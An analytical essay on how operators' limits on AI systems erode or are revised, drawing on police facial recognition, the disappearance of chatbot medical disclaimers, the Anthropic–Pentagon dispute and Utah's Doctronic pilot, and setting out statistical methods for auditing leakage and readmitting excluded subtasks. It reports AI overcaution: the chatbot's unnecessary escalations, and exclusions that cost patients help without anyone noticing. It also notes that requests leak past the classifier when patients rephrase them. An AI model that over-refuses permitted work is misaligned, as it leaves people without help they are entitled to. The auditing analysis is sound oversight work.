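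In January 2025 the Washington Post published an investigation of 23 police departments with detailed records of their use of facial recognition software. In 15 of them, officers had arrested people matched by the software and had found no independent evidence against them, in most cases contrary to department policy. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The newspaper knew of eight wrongful arrests in the United States after such matches, and found that basic police work, such as checking an alibi, could have ruled those people out.

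Officers could easily ignore the rule that a facial recognition match is only a lead, because nothing in the software enforced it. The Michigan search report that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams in January 2020 stated that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. The police arrested him after a security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video, picked his picture from a set of six.

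A line-up of this kind adds little evidence, even though it looks independent of the software's match. The software has searched a huge number of faces for the one most like the culprit, so a witness may well choose that person even if they are innocent. Defendants often don't know that the police used facial recognition, which makes it hard for a court to notice that the rest of the case depends on it.

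Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up, and they agreed to audit earlier cases. This rule is better drafted than "leads only" because it specifically prohibits the shortcut officers had been taking. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2024 similarly requires independent evidence in addition to a match to establish probable cause.

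Other cities have kept the weaker rule. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a facial recognition match and a photo line-up. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described and his phone records placed him miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case that summer. In New Orleans, a 2022 ordinance restricted facial recognition to searches for specific suspects in serious crimes. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that city police had nevertheless received automatic alerts for two years from a private camera network that scanned passers-by for wanted people. The police chief suspended the alerts shortly before the article appeared.

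The technology has helped police find suspects in serious crimes who might otherwise have escaped, and eyewitnesses make mistakes too. These are good reasons to use matches as leads, but they don't justify dropping the extra evidence, because requiring it does little harm compared with jailing the wrong person.

### Medical answers from general-purpose assistants

In the first three cases, people exceeded written limits that stayed in place. With general-purpose assistants, the makers changed what users saw.

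Early chatbots often included a reminder that they were not doctors when they answered medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models released between 2022 and 2025 did this, using 500 medical questions and 1,500 images divided equally between mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell to about 1 per cent in 2025, from 26.3 per cent in 2022 for the questions and 19.6 per cent in 2023 for the images.

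The companies had not announced any decision to drop the disclaimers. Training may have removed them gradually, because people who rate answers tend to dislike boilerplate. Their loss may have changed users' behaviour very little, since the evidence on notices and drug warnings suggests that disclaimers are a weak safeguard. But without them the assistant sounds more certain, and users have one less sign that nobody has checked the answer.

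OpenAI's written policy remained stricter than ChatGPT's actual behaviour. The October 2025 version barred people from using the company's services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Some users concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health AI, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed and that the rule was not new. Earlier versions of the policy had contained a similar rule.

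The rule makes sense for a business that wants to sell medical advice written by ChatGPT. It's less clear how it applies to someone who asks ChatGPT about their own medication, since a useful answer is likely to be tailored to them and no professional is involved. Either the rule covers that conversation, in which case users break it constantly and the company doesn't enforce it, or the policy places almost no limit on the most common medical use.

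In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and data from fitness apps. The company said the service was meant to support medical care, not to replace it or to provide diagnosis or treatment. It also said more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. Demand on that scale gives a company both a commercial reason to loosen a limit and a good argument for doing so, because refusing would send many people to worse sources or leave them with none.

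OpenAI had some evidence that its models had improved, so the change was at least partly a revision based on testing. In 2025 it published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 test conversations about health with marking criteria written by 262 physicians, and its newer models scored much better on it than its older ones. But a model can score well on average and still do badly on a dangerous subtask. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health had recommended less urgent care than was needed in about half of the emergencies they described to it.

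The test used written cases, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. The results still suggest that the company could have allowed general health questions while keeping a firm rule for possible emergencies, such as always advising the user to seek help immediately.

### The dispute over military use

In July 2025 the US defence department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of people within the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The department then pressed Anthropic to remove both exclusions, and the company refused.

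The department said it had no interest in using the models for either purpose. It argued that existing law and its own policies already governed surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that a private company should not have a say in lawful military operations. A commander who depends on a system needs to know it will work, and can't stop to settle the meaning of a contract with a supplier. Elected governments, unlike software companies, answer to voters for how they use force.

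Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February 2026. He argued that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for national defence, and said that the company had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable.

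He objected to surveillance for a different reason. The government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Better models would make this worse. Evidence of reliability could therefore justify allowing autonomous weapons back into the permitted scope, but it would not answer the objection to surveillance.

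If the department truly had no plans for either use, it would have lost little by accepting the exclusions, and Anthropic would have lost little by removing them if the law already ruled both uses out. The two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide in unclear cases, such as those involving purchased data.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts its role in defence work. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. Neither court decided whether a supplier's limits on military use were wise.

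Anthropic kept its exclusions, but on the day of the president's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, although the company accepted the wording about lawful use. It soon added more explicit language on surveillance. A customer that dislikes one supplier's exclusion can often find another supplier, and whether the excluded work is allowed then depends on the new supplier's terms.

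Other companies had already loosened similar limits without a public dispute. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google cited global competition and the need for democracies to lead in AI, but concerns about what rivals might do are not evidence that the excluded uses had become safer.

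### Erosion or justified revision

The table judges each change by whether evidence of safety supported it, the test that separates revision from erosion.

| Who moved the limit | What they did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Drivers used Autopilot on unsuitable roads or without supervising it | Erosion |
| Users | Police arrested people on the strength of a match | Erosion |
| Users | Clinicians may use adult imaging tools on children | Depends on local testing and the alternatives; frequency unknown |
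| Sellers | Exer Labs, SeniorLife and RadLogics advertised uses beyond their permission, according to the FDA | Erosion |
| A customer | The defence department pressed for the removal of two exclusions | Attempted removal without evidence of reliability; Anthropic refused |
| Makers | Chatbots stopped giving medical disclaimers | Erosion, though probably of a weak safeguard |
| Makers | OpenAI launched a health product | Partly justified by testing, with doubts about emergencies |
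| Makers | OpenAI and Google dropped broad pledges on military use | A change of policy that did not rest on safety evidence |

Some of these changes had more than one cause. Drivers misused Autopilot, but Tesla chose the name and let the system operate on unsuitable roads. A software restriction would have addressed the problem more directly than better warnings, which would seem like the remedy if misuse were the only cause.

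A change can also be defensible without meeting the test. A government may decide that it needs a weapon despite its flaws, just as a doctor may try an unproven drug on a dying patient. Whoever makes such a decision is accepting a risk and should say so rather than imply that the risk is gone.

Users and sellers mostly acted without telling anybody, so the written limit stayed in place and outsiders had little reason to look for a problem. What they had done came to light only through inspectors, journalists or a crash. Makers usually changed a published policy or launched a product, which others could at least criticise. The disappearance of disclaimers was an exception, because researchers had to compare several years of models to notice it.

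### Why these cases can't show how often limits hold

All five cases attracted attention because a limit failed or came under attack. A police officer who gets a match, checks the suspect's alibi and lets him go is unlikely to make the news. The cases therefore show how limits fail, but they can't show how often this happens.

This kind of selection can make limits seem to fail far more often than they do. Suppose that operators set 1,000 limits and 50 of them fail. If the press reports 90 per cent of the failures but only 1 per cent of the limits that hold, it will cover 45 failures and about 10 successes. A reader would think that more than four in five limits fail, when the true figure is one in 20.

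Even the cases with numbers rarely include the denominator needed to calculate how often limits were ignored. The Washington Post found that 15 of 23 departments had made at least one uncorroborated arrest, but this doesn't show what share of matches led to one, and departments that keep detailed records may differ from the rest. NHTSA's 956 crashes came from a fleet of about two million cars, but the count excludes trips in which drivers used Autopilot as intended, or misused it and arrived safely.

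Clark and colleagues came closest to a fair sample, because they chose devices by clearance date and type of software before looking for discrepancies. They found discrepancies in 15 of 119 devices, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8 to 20 per cent for the underlying rate. But they couldn't retrieve the summaries for about 2,400 of the 3,500 devices they screened, and they measured what companies advertised rather than what users did, which is harder to observe.

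Reported cases can also understate how often limits erode. Journalists and regulators find only some failures, and a limit that erodes without a crash or a lawsuit may never come to light. The published evidence would look much the same whether off-label use of AI devices was rare or routine.

To find out how often limits hold, someone would have to list every limit when an operator sets it and then track them all, as medical researchers register a trial before they know its result. The list would include Garfield's bar on case law and the exclusions in Utah's agreements with Doctronic and Nolla. For each limit, the operator would report how many excluded requests arrived, how many the system carried out and whether anyone had changed the limit's wording.

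## Detecting drift and deciding when to readmit a subtask

An exclusion can weaken without anyone intending it. Patients find new ways to phrase a request, a supplier updates the model, or staff get used to approving replies they should have stopped. The clinic therefore has to keep checking whether its bans on dose changes and drug-interaction questions hold, and whether they are still needed, because a later model may do this work better than the nurse.

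### Auditing for leakage

The refusal log can't be used to measure leakage because, of the excluded requests, it contains only those the system recognised. The rest are among the answered messages and look like permitted work. Suppose the log contains 490 refusals in one month and 400 three months later. Patients may have learnt to phone the nurse instead, or leakage may have risen from 2 to 20 per cent of 500 requests. The log also includes wrongly refused renewals, so its total could stay steady while leakage and over-refusal both rise.

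An auditor should start from the incoming messages and decide which ones ask for excluded work before seeing what the assistant did with them. If leakage is 2 per cent, the chance that n excluded requests include at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^n. For a 95 per cent chance of catching one:

1 − 0.98^n ≥ 0.95, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

The auditor must therefore check 149 excluded requests. Lower rates of leakage take more.

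| Leakage to detect | Excluded requests to check | Time the clinic takes to receive them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 4 days |
| 2% | 149 | 9 days |
| 1% | 299 | 18 days |
| 0.5% | 598 | 36 days |

If the assistant refused all 149 requests, the leakage rate is probably below 2 per cent. If it answered one, the exclusion leaks, but the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4 per cent.

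Excluded requests are only 5 per cent of the clinic's messages, so an auditor reading at random would have to read about 3,000 to find 149. A program could pick out messages that mention two drugs or a dose, as long as the auditor also reads a random sample of the rest. The program should be separate from the assistant's classifier, or it will tend to miss the same messages.

The auditor should also sample the two subtasks separately. A random sample of 149 would include only about 30 drug-interaction questions, although each leaked one does five times as much harm as a leaked dose change. If 2 per cent of drug-interaction questions leak, an auditor who checks all 100 that arrive in a month has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one leak.

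### Other signs of drift

Requests close to the boundary may give an earlier warning. The clinic can count renewal requests that mention a changed dose, and messages that scored just below the classifier's blocking threshold. A rise suggests that patients are finding wording that gets through, perhaps unintentionally. The clinic can also send the assistant the same 200 indirect requests every week. Since the requests stay the same, the system must have changed if the assistant starts answering more of them.

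Overrides are harder to interpret because when the nurse releases a reply that the classifier blocked, the classifier may have raised a false alarm or the nurse may have let excluded work through. Someone other than the nurse should read a sample of these replies.

Complaints are the weakest signal. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to tell users how to complain to the state and to report any harm it learns about from a prescription renewal. But a patient who gets the wrong dose may never find out, while one the assistant refuses knows immediately, so complaints tend to push an operator towards loosening its limits.

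The clinic also needs to track what happens to the requests it passes on. If its monthly calls to refused patients show that fewer are getting an answer within a day, the exclusion is doing more harm than before, even though the assistant's record looks the same. The Utah agreement covers part of this by requiring a quarterly analysis of the cases the chatbot escalates to a physician.

### Who should do the auditing

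An operator that earns more from wider use has a reason to read ambiguous results favourably, and several of Doctronic's early results are ambiguous. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports figures for the first five months, when the company's own physicians judged the chatbot's decisions. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, and either that physician or a second one agreed with 97 per cent.

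The 97 per cent agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. A fairer check would also send a second physician some of the cases the first had approved.

Even the 91 per cent figure has a weakness, because ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot never asked about a symptom, the physician might not have known that anything was missing.

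The State of Utah has since begun an independent review and lists third-party validation of the company's data among its improvements to the pilot. The agreement makes such validation possible by requiring the company to log every decision point and keep the logs available. An outside auditor should draw the sample directly from those logs, not from the excerpts the company puts in its monthly reports.

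The clinic's own staff can do the weekly checks. The clinic could ask a clinician from another practice, whose pay doesn't depend on the result, to do the audit used to decide whether to widen the assistant's scope. The supplier shouldn't choose the auditor or the messages to be audited.

### Three tests for readmission

A decision to lift an exclusion counts as readmission, not erosion, if it passes three tests:

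- The evidence concerns the excluded subtask itself.
- Whoever set the limit, or has authority over it, makes the decision.
- Someone records the decision and the reasons for it, and the operator can reverse it.

Doctronic's plans show how the tests apply. The company left all injectable drugs off its list for safety, and its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hoped to add some, including diabetes and weight-loss drugs, once the system had proved safe. The state must approve a longer list and can end the pilot, so the change could easily pass the tests of authority and reversibility. Evidence would be harder to provide, because thousands of correct renewals of blood pressure tablets would show very little about whether the chatbot can tell when a patient is injecting a drug wrongly.

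Another possible change could fail the test of authority. The physicians judged 31 per cent of the chatbot's clinical escalations to be overly cautious, and Doctronic's other chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This time the evidence concerns the right subtask, but the signed agreement gives no values for its safety thresholds, so the company might be able to loosen them without amending the contract. The state seems in less of a hurry. In its data sheet, which ACDIS quotes, it calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and adds that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

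Authority doesn't guarantee expertise, either. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce claimed "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if the pilot missed its safety benchmarks, and invited the medical board to help review the data. That arrangement passes the test, although a state that widened the list against its doctors' advice would have to explain why.

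Reversing a decision also requires available staff and working tools, not just a contract clause. If the clinic readmits dose changes and gives the nurse other work, nobody will be free to take them back when the assistant fails. The clinic should keep the nurse's time available and the classifier running until the new arrangement has proved reliable.

These tests matter most when each step looks small. Michelle Mello, the health law professor quoted by Stanford Law School, warned of "scope creep", in which people approve one use of AI and soon find they have allowed far more than they intended. Utah's approval of one prescription renewal pilot doesn't justify approving the next, because each covers different drugs and uses a different system.

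### What Utah's review stages can show

If physicians find no serious errors among the first 250 patients in the Doctronic pilot, the rule of three shows only that the rate of such errors is probably below 1.2 per cent. Finding none among the next 1,000 would lower that limit to 0.3 per cent.

The bounds apply to renewals as a whole. If the 1,250 patients were spread evenly over some 190 drugs, each drug would have six or seven patients. Even if the chatbot handled all seven correctly, its error rate on that drug could still be as high as about 35 per cent. To bring the bound down to 1 per cent for every drug, physicians would have to check about 57,000 renewals.

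The state's later decision to review 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines helps most where the group is small. If the reviews were split evenly, five blood thinners would get about 50 each, which gives a bound of 6 per cent per drug. In an average group, with about 21 drugs, each would get 12 reviews, and the bound would be 22 per cent. In practice, common drugs would get more reviews and rare ones fewer. Physicians can reasonably assume that the chatbot treats two similar blood pressure drugs alike, but not that it treats a blood pressure drug and a heart rhythm drug alike.

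The second stage may also be weaker than the agreement suggests, because Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10 per cent of cases. If physicians checked only 100 cases and found no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

A pass mark makes the decision clearer but leaves similar uncertainty. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health passes if it has at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests. With four, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 3.6 per cent. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 would also pass, with a true rate of up to 1.6 per cent. Doctronic's agreement rates of 91 and 97 per cent would both have failed Legion's first test. The two companies handle different drugs and may define agreement differently, but the comparison shows that the decision can depend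 heavily on whether anyone sets a pass mark beforehand.

In the final stage, the monthly sample covers 5 to 10 per cent of renewals. If Doctronic's chatbot handled 1,000 renewals a month, a fault that affected one in 100 would have a 39 to 63 per cent chance of appearing in that sample. Those odds are adequate for a common, mild fault that can wait another month. For blood thinners, the state could require a larger sample.

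### The cost of an outdated exclusion

Suppose the clinic's supplier releases a better model, which gets 4 per cent of dose changes and 8 per cent of drug-interaction questions wrong. Staff still get 5 and 10 per cent wrong.

| Who answers | Harm from dose changes | Harm from drug interactions | Total a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| The new model | 160 | 160 | 320 |

Keeping the exclusions now increases harm by 80 units a month. If waiting for the nurse has the same weight as before, staff account for 900 units and the increase is 580. The clinic won't see either figure in its records, because the assistant produces no results on excluded subtasks.

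Utah's pilot gives a rough idea of the downside of caution. The chatbot escalated 28 per cent of cases, and physicians thought 31 per cent of the clinical escalations unnecessary, so up to 9 per cent of all requests may have gone to a physician needlessly. Pavelle, using the company's figures, attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines, and about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no robust evidence of the pilot's benefits, because it and the company had agreed to measure safety first. Starting with safety is sensible, but until somebody measures the benefits, refusing a patient will appear to do no harm.

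The clinic can't simply assume that the new model is better. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 4 and 5 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95)/(0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

graded answers from the assistant and as many from the nurse. Even if both answer every message, that takes 17 months of dose changes. Telling 8 from 10 per cent on drug interactions takes about 3,200 questions, or 32 months.

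The comparison takes so long because the two rates are close, which also means that a wrong choice does little harm. On dose changes, the difference is only 40 units a month. The clinic needs much less evidence to decide whether the assistant is good enough than to decide whether it is better than the nurse. If waiting is counted, the break-even error rate on drug interactions is 15 per cent. If the new model's true error rate is 8 per cent, about 140 graded questions would probably be enough to show that it is below 15 per cent, and the clinic receives that many in six weeks.

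Even if none of the 140 answers in the shorter test contained a life-threatening error, the rate of such errors could still be about 2 per cent. The clinic should set a separate, stricter requirement for these errors before it looks at the results.

### Getting the evidence sooner

If the clinic has kept its old messages, it can test the new model on them instead of waiting for new ones. The nurse has been answering dose-change requests since the exclusion began, and the new model could answer the same requests in an afternoon. The clinic would have to give the model each patient's record as it stood on the day of the request, because later entries could reveal the right answer. The clinic also can't learn from old messages how a patient would have replied to a question from the assistant.

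Grading would then be the slow part. At three minutes an answer, grading two answers to each of 6,700 messages takes 670 hours. Comparing the two answers message by message can reduce the number of messages needed if the nurse and the assistant tend to fail on the same ones. If both are wrong on 2 per cent of messages, about 3,900 messages are enough.

Simulated cases are useful for testing rare dangers, such as a patient who mentions a new blood thinner only in passing. But cases by the same writer tend to resemble one another, and real patients leave out details that a writer wouldn't think to omit. The clinic should therefore use simulated cases mainly to reject a model, not to approve one.

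Pooling results across clinics shortens the wait for real messages. Twenty clinics of the same size would receive 6,700 dose-change requests in less than a month. They would all have to use the same model and instructions and define a dose change in the same way. Error rates also differ between clinics, so messages from one clinic aren't fully independent. If the correlation within a clinic is only 0.01, the 6,700 messages give about as much information on the assistant's error rate as 1,500 independent ones:

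6,700/(1 + 334 × 0.01) ≈ 1,500

Comparing the assistant with the nurse within each clinic reduces this problem. A regulator could organise the pooling. Utah has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals, and it could require pilots that cover similar work to report results in the same form.

In silent running, the assistant drafts a reply to each new message, but nobody sees it until the nurse has answered. A clinician then grades both replies without knowing which is which. This tests the assistant on current patients without exposing them to its mistakes, and it avoids the weakness in Doctronic's first stage, where physicians judged from information the chatbot had collected. But the clinic has to pay for both the nurse and the grading, and the test covers only first replies.

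After that, the clinic can release the subtask in stages. It might readmit 100 dose changes a month for patients on a single drug, with the nurse approving each reply, and later let the assistant send replies before the nurse checks them the same day. The clinic should decide in advance what would make it withdraw permission. For example, it might grade all 100 replies and stop the release if 9 or more are wrong. If the assistant's true error rate were 4 per cent, this rule would stop the release by chance in about 2 per cent of months. If the true rate were still 10 per cent, the rule would stop the release with a probability of 68 per cent in the first month and 90 per cent within two months. The clinic should also stop the release at once after any life-threatening error.

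Doctronic's signed agreement has stages but does not specify what result would return the pilot from sampling to full review. Officials may hesitate to shut down a service that many patients use, but returning it to the previous stage would be much less disruptive.

### Predetermined change control plans

US medical device law lets a manufacturer and the FDA agree on how a change will be tested before it is made. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one.

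The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan include

- a description of the planned modifications,
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and
- an assessment of their impact.

Such plans can be used in the 510(k) procedure and the two other main routes to market. The FDA published an earlier final version of its guidance in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that this version broadened the title from machine learning to AI-enabled software in general. Other countries may follow, since RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for these plans.

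The main benefit is that the manufacturer commits to a method before it knows the result. For a regulated assistant like the clinic's, a plan might allow retraining on recent messages if the new version then answers 1,500 unseen questions without a severe error. If the new version made two severe errors, the manufacturer couldn't decide afterwards that two was acceptable. The manufacturer would still run the test itself, so the quality of the evidence depends on how precisely the plan describes the questions and the grading.

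A plan usually can't be used to lift an exclusion, because the changes it covers must keep the device within its intended use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission. If the FDA had cleared an assistant for renewals only, adding advice on drug interactions would normally require one. A plan suits smaller changes, such as making the assistant more accurate at renewals.

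These plans also depend on the manufacturer knowing what it will change, and a company that builds its product on another company's language model may not know. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists some of the FDA's concerns, including that such devices perform several subtasks and may change when the underlying model does. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA paper raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own.

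The paper also suggests a "competency assessment", modelled loosely on physician training, in which benchmark tests are followed by confirmation in clinical use. This would suit readmission well because the operator could assess one subtask at a time. But it is a proposal for discussion, not a rule, and MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

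### When the underlying model changes

A new model makes only some of the clinic's evidence out of date. The nurse's error rate still holds, and the clinic can still use the graded messages to test any model. But the assistant's error rates, leakage and confidence thresholds apply only to the old version. Even a new prompt can make them wrong, as it did in Salem and colleagues' tests.

This is another reason a 17-month comparison is impractical. If the supplier replaces its model every six months, the clinic would collect at most 2,400 dose-change messages for each version. It would be comparing the nurse with three versions of the assistant, and the combined results would not accurately describe any one of them.

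When the clinic changes to a new model, it should at first keep its exclusions in place and put any readmitted subtask back under the nurse's approval, even if the model scores well on general tests. It can then rerun its archive of graded messages and the leakage audit, which might take a couple of weeks if the graders are ready. The results would also show whether each exclusion is still needed, so a change of model is a good time to reconsider them.

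The clinic can do this only if it knows the model has changed. Its contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available until the tests are finished. If the supplier updates the model without telling anyone, the clinic may first detect the change through the 200 requests it sends every week.
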